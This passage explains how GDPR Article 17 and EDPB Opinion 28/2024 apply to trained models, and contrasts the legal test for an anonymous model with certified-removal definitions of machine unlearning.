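Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) obliges an organization to erase a person's data without undue delay on certain grounds, such as when the person has withdrawn consent or the organization has processed the data unlawfully. Exceptions include freedom of expression and legal claims. The article doesn't mention trained models, so its effect on them depends partly on whether a model contains personal data.

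The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data-protection authorities, addressed that question in Opinion 28/2024. Under the opinion, a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if people are very unlikely to obtain personal data from it, whether by extracting it directly or by querying the model, using any means they are reasonably likely to use. Authorities assess this case by case. If a developer trained a model on unlawfully processed data, the authorities can order corrective measures, up to erasing the model.

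Neither text sets a value of ε or names an unlearning method, and the legal test differs from certified removal. A model could closely match one retrained without Anna's data and still reveal Ben's. A model could also fail certified removal because an expert can detect that Anna's record was in the training data, even though nobody can extract the record. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is very strong and that weaker ones may satisfy the people who ask for deletion. A developer who deletes data with a damped Newton step would therefore still need evidence from attempts to extract the person's data, including queries that resemble the deleted record.
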